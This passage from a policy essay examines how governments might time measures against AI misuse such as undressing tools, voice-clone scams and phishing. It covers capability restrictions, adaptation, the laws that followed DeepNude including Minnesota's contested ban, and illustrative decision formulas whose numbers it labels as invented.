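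For undressing tools, the easy period lasted less than a week. DeepNude's makers withdrew the program after five days, when thousands of people already had copies. But acting later looks less hopeless than it did for cars, because hardly anyone depends on undressing websites for anything worthwhile. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 such sites, which found that 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 let users sign in through Google. Those companies could drop the sites with little harm to anyone else. General image editors are harder to restrict, since many people use them for harmless purposes.

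Collingridge argued against relying on better predictions, which people who track data requirements hope to make. If he was right, the best early measures do some good even when the prediction is wrong, and governments can easily reverse them.

### Restricting what tools can do

Societies usually deal with misuse late, by punishing the people responsible, because by then they know what someone did. Anderljung and Hazell argue for restricting the capability itself when later measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high and the restriction spares most legitimate uses. They propose comparing the two sides with a formula:

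$$\frac{\text{number of misuses}\times\text{average harm}}{\text{number of uses}\times\text{average benefit}}\times\frac{\text{share of misuses caught}\times\text{effect on each}}{\text{share of uses caught}\times\text{effect on each}}$$

The score is the harm a restriction prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. The paper inverts the second fraction, but the comparison only works in this form. Suppose one edit in 1,000 on a general image editor is abusive and does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary edit does good. Shutting down the editor would score 0.1, because it would destroy ten times as much benefit as the harm it prevented. A filter that blocked 90% of abusive edits and 1% of ordinary ones would score 9. Under the same assumption about harm, shutting down an undressing site where 95 in 100 pictures are abusive would score 1,900.

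Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude as an example of a capability the world would be better off without. In 2023, they expected filters on general image generators to block many more innocent requests than harmful ones. The drop in sexualised pictures after xAI tightened Grok's safeguards suggests that filters can now do better, at least against blunt requests. Phishing is harder to filter because a harmful email can look just like a marketing email. Anderljung and Hazell cite a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, a ratio of only about three to one.

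Critics object that restrictions become less effective over time. Anyone could disable the safety filter in early versions of one popular image generator by deleting a few lines of code. Building a new system also gets cheaper; Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that a government trying to stop the spread would have to keep expanding its powers, until it decided which models anyone could release. They cite encryption as a warning. The US government tried to restrict it because it might help criminals, but courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became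 the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on undressing services hardly fits this description if a legislature passes it after years of documented abuse, because the ban burdens the services that make the abusive pictures. Their objection applies much more strongly to restrictions on general image and voice models.

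### Adapting before access widens

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) assume that a capability will spread and ask how society could reduce the harm. They distinguish measures that discourage harmful use, measures that stop it from succeeding, and measures that limit the damage afterwards. Examples for scam calls in a relative's cloned voice could be prosecution, a habit of hanging up and calling the relative back, and refunds from the bank. They argue for adaptation on grounds similar to the critics' doubts about restriction: more and more people can build these systems, users can remove safeguards, and restrictions also block good uses.

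Adaptation can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour adaptation, admit that governments have neglected it, partly because it needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies. Adaptation can also shift the burden to potential victims. Ding and colleagues note that schools in Australia and South Korea have let students remove their pictures from the yearbook for fear of deepfakes. Students who do this give up their place in the yearbook to protect themselves, and the measure puts no burden on the abusers.

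Pilz and colleagues focus on the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who will misuse it. They expect companies with the most computing power to discover most such capabilities first, and want governments to require these companies to share what they learn. Their prediction partly fits voice cloning, since Microsoft researchers published a system that needed three seconds of speech, and officials later began warning about clones of relatives' voices. It doesn't fit undressing tools, because DeepNude came from a small team that no government was watching.

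Pilz and colleagues generally advocate adaptation, but they think governments may have to act early to restrict capabilities that strongly favour the attacker. Fake sexual images seem to be such a case. Better detection software can expose a fake recording of a chief executive, but proving that a sexual image is fake doesn't undo the humiliation. Their argument therefore gives a reason to restrict undressing tools.

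Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a capability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. She distinguishes policies aimed at whatever the most advanced systems can do from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so controls on it must cover more and more people. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because of traces in the soil. The number of photographs needed for misuse has fallen in roughly this way. A government could conceivably police collections of 10,000 pictures of one woman, but not possession of a single picture.

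Toner writes that companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and forecasters can lengthen it by identifying the capability sooner. Tracking data requirements would be one way to do the latter. She warns that the buffer could still be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly made systems the public already has more dangerous. She was writing about hacking and biological weapons, which may take longer to spread than an undressing program did. The free Telegram bot appeared less than three weeks after DeepNude, too soon for even a fast legislature to act, so only measures already in place could have helped.

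### The laws that followed DeepNude

DeepNude appeared on 23 June 2019 and made it possible to create a fake nude from one photograph. The table gives the time from that date to some of the main laws. Mai and colleagues describe the national laws, and Digital Policy Alert's *Minnesota Senate adopted bill prohibiting access to nudification technology* gives the dates for Minnesota.

| Measure | Date | Time after DeepNude |
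|---|---|---|
| Virginia: crime to share fake intimate images in order to harass | In force July 2019 | 8 days |
| California: victims can sue | In force January 2020 | 6 months |
| England and Wales: crime to share | Act passed 2023 | Over 4 years |
| United States: federal crime to share | Signed May 2025 | Almost 6 years |
| England and Wales: crime to create | Act passed 2025 | About 6 years |
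| United States: platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | In force May 2026 | Almost 7 years |
| England and Wales: crime to make or supply image generators for this purpose | Act passed 2026 | About 7 years |
| Minnesota: ban on undressing services | In force August 2026 | Just over 7 years |
| European Union: ban on undressing tools | In force December 2026 | Almost 7½ years |

An EU directive from 2024 also requires member states to make sharing these images a crime, but gives them until June 2027. Both American federal measures come from the Take It Down Act, which gave platforms a year to prepare.

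Virginia's legislature passed its law months before DeepNude existed, when face swaps still took hundreds of pictures. The law was on time, but it applied only to people who shared images with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. It could do little about an anonymous user of a foreign bot who kept the picture on his phone. The order of the measures therefore matters more than the delay in the table. Lawmakers first targeted people who shared images and took about seven years to target the services that made them.

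Most American states are still at the earlier stage. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on these images, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly addressed technology companies. Among those five, the laws in California and New York regulate the platforms where people post images. Tennessee bans tools designed to make them, while Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider of a tool that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make them. An undressing app that nobody had used yet could therefore be illegal in Tennessee but not in Arkansas.

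The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users create realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original picture didn't show. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The ban exempts services that require substantial technological or artistic skill from the user, so it depends on how easy a tool is to use, not how many pictures it needs. A difficult face-swap program that needs 3,000 images might be exempt, but so might one that needs a single image and an afternoon of expert work. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because ease of use has been a better guide to the timing of abuse than the data requirement has.

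Minnesota's law seems to have had a quick effect. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI changed Grok in the state after the law took effect on 1 August and before a judge refused, on 4 September, to suspend it during the lawsuit. But xAI had already sued. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports that the company argued the law was too broad and could cover harmless pictures of people in swimwear. xAI also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 banned images could owe $50 billion. The swimwear argument has some basis, because the state's legal definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh.

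A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law on 31 July and again on 4 September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law while xAI's appeal continues, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The law had come into force 17 months after the bill was introduced, and it stayed in force for nine weeks. A legislature that wants to act early therefore has to allow time for lawsuits as well as votes.

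### Hundreds of pictures, about twenty, and one

A government that accepted the data hypothesis could prepare measures in stages, starting each when the requirement fell far enough for it to make sense:

| Pictures needed | Who is at risk | Measures that begin to make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | Public figures, and people whose partners or friends have many pictures of them | Criminal law, support for victims, a first survey |
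| About twenty | Many active users of social media | Consent checks, limits on bulk downloading, rules for sites that share models |
| One | Almost anyone with a profile picture | Bans on undressing services, filters in general image tools, fast removal by platforms |

Criminal law should come first. At the start, ex-partners can misuse the technology because they already have the pictures they need, and they are easier to identify and punish than strangers. Legislators also don't have to predict how the technology will develop. Mai and colleagues note that the English offence of creating intimate images covers both real and synthetic ones. Support for victims is useful at this stage too, since victims of abuse involving real images need much the same help with removing pictures and talking to the police. Both measures would still be useful if the data requirement never fell any further.

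When fine-tuning a model takes about twenty pictures of a person, the service can ask that person to consent, for example by recording a short video while reading out a random phrase. Most customers would accept an extra minute for something they do once per person. Social networks can also make it harder for strangers to copy whole albums. Both measures are practical only for a limited time. Once one picture is enough, slowing down bulk downloads no longer protects anyone, and a consent check on every edit would annoy people retouching a wedding photograph. An attacker might also use one AI tool to fake the consent required by another. Neither measure stops people who train models on their own computers.

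Once a tool needs only one picture, almost every measure has to target the tool or the resulting image, because the source picture is already out of anyone's control. A filter that blocks sexual images of real people interferes with few legitimate edits. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which helps, but a whole school can see the picture in that time. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, which works less well when someone can make a slightly different picture in seconds.

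App stores can act without waiting for a law. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report that found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage. Payment companies can also act, and 47 state attorneys general asked them in 2025 to stop serving sellers of these images and tools.

Defenses against fraud need a different schedule. If someone phones in a relative's voice asking for money, the family can hang up and call the relative on a number they already have. A company can do the same before a large transfer. This *call-back verification* takes a few minutes and also works against human impostors, so there was never a reason to delay it until voice cloning needed only seconds of speech. For tailored phishing, a plan triggered by a falling data requirement would never have started,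 because the requirement was already only one or two facts. A government would have had to watch the cost per email instead.

### Choosing a trigger

Acting on a false alarm wastes money and annoys people, while waiting for victims means that some people suffer harm that an earlier measure would have prevented. Let $p$ be the chance that wide harm will follow, $C$ the cost of a measure, and $L$ the extra harm if the government waits for victims to appear before adopting it. Acting now costs $C$ whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the harm never comes, and $L + C$ if it does, because the government then adopts the measure anyway. Acting now is the better choice when

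$$p > \frac{C}{L + C}$$

The invented set of 100 technologies used earlier to illustrate false alarms gives two values for $p$. Wide harm followed in 15% of cases where the data requirement fell, and in 2.5% where it didn't. The costs and harms below are also invented:

| Measure | Cost ($C$) | Extra harm from waiting ($L$) | Act now if the chance of wide harm is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
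| Advice to call relatives back | 1 | 50 | 2% | Act without waiting for a fall |
| Consent checks | 4 | 60 | 6% | Act when the requirement falls |
| Licences for all image editors | 40 | 80 | 33% | Wait for evidence of harm |

With these numbers, a falling data requirement changes the decision only for consent checks. Calling back is so little burden that it makes sense even at 2.5%, and licensing is so much burden that 15% isn't enough. In general, the fall matters for measures where the harm from waiting is about 6 to 39 times the burden of acting. Even a quite accurate indicator could be irrelevant to most measures a government might take.

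The same kind of calculation can help choose the data requirement at which to act. Suppose the requirement fell to about twenty items for 60 technologies, nine of which later did wide harm, and then to one item for 30 of the 60, including eight of the harmful nine. Consent checks prevent 60 units of harm in each harmful case if they begin at twenty items, but only 30 if they begin at one, because less time remains. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of four units. Compared with waiting for victims, starting at twenty items prevents 540 units and wastes 204 on 51 false alarms, a gain of 336. Starting at one item prevents 240 and wastes 88 on 22 false alarms, a gain of 152. The earlier trigger is better despite having more than twice as many false alarms. If each false alarm wasted 20 units instead of four, both triggers would be worse than waiting.

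Nobody knows the real values to put in the formula, and people would disagree about how to weigh a humiliated teenager against a delayed product. But under the formula, early action is easier to justify if the law expires after two years unless the legislature renews it, because that limits the harm from a false alarm. An expiry date also addresses Collingridge's concern about measures that governments can't undo. The legislature could also pass a law in advance and let a regulator switch on its duties when tests show that the data requirement has fallen to a set level. That would avoid a delay like Minnesota's 17 months, though companies would probably challenge the tests in court, especially where the margin of error is wide.

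A government could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second sign, such as a free tool that needs no skill. For voice cloning, this would have meant waiting about five years after the rough copies of 2018. For undressing tools, a second sign would have given no extra warning, because DeepNude introduced the low data requirement and the easy tool on the same day.

### Where the requirement can still fall

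It is too late to use falling data requirements as an early warning for ordinary fake images of faces and short voice clips. A tool can't use less than one photograph, and a fall from three seconds of speech to two would expose hardly anyone new. The last stage of the plan should already be in force for these misuses. Anyone looking for the next surge should watch which large platforms add editing tools, which requests those tools block and how much they cost.

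However, the floor applies only to a particular task at a particular quality. One photograph can be enough to make a short video clip, but a long and varied one may still take many. Strangers often accept a voice clone that a close relative might not, and every voice-cloning model that Jin and colleagues tested did worse when other people were talking in the recording. If tools overcome that problem, they could imitate someone whose only public speech is in the background of a friend's birthday video, even if they still need the same number of seconds of speech.

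The data requirement for identifying anonymous writers has more room to fall. In the experiment with film discussions, software did well only with people who had mentioned many of the same films in both places. A government could fund advice for people who depend on anonymity, such as whistleblowers and victims of stalking, before software can do as well with only two shared films. The advice would be cheap, and useful even if software never improved that much, so by the sums above the government shouldn't wait for a trigger to fund it.

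Impersonating someone through a long conversation probably takes more data than any of these. The caller who imitated Ferrari's chief executive had a good enough voice but didn't know which book the executive had recommended a few days earlier. To answer such questions, software would need a person's messages, diary or emails, and nobody seems to have measured how much of this material it would need. If the amount fell, anyone whose messages had leaked would be at risk, however little they had posted in public.
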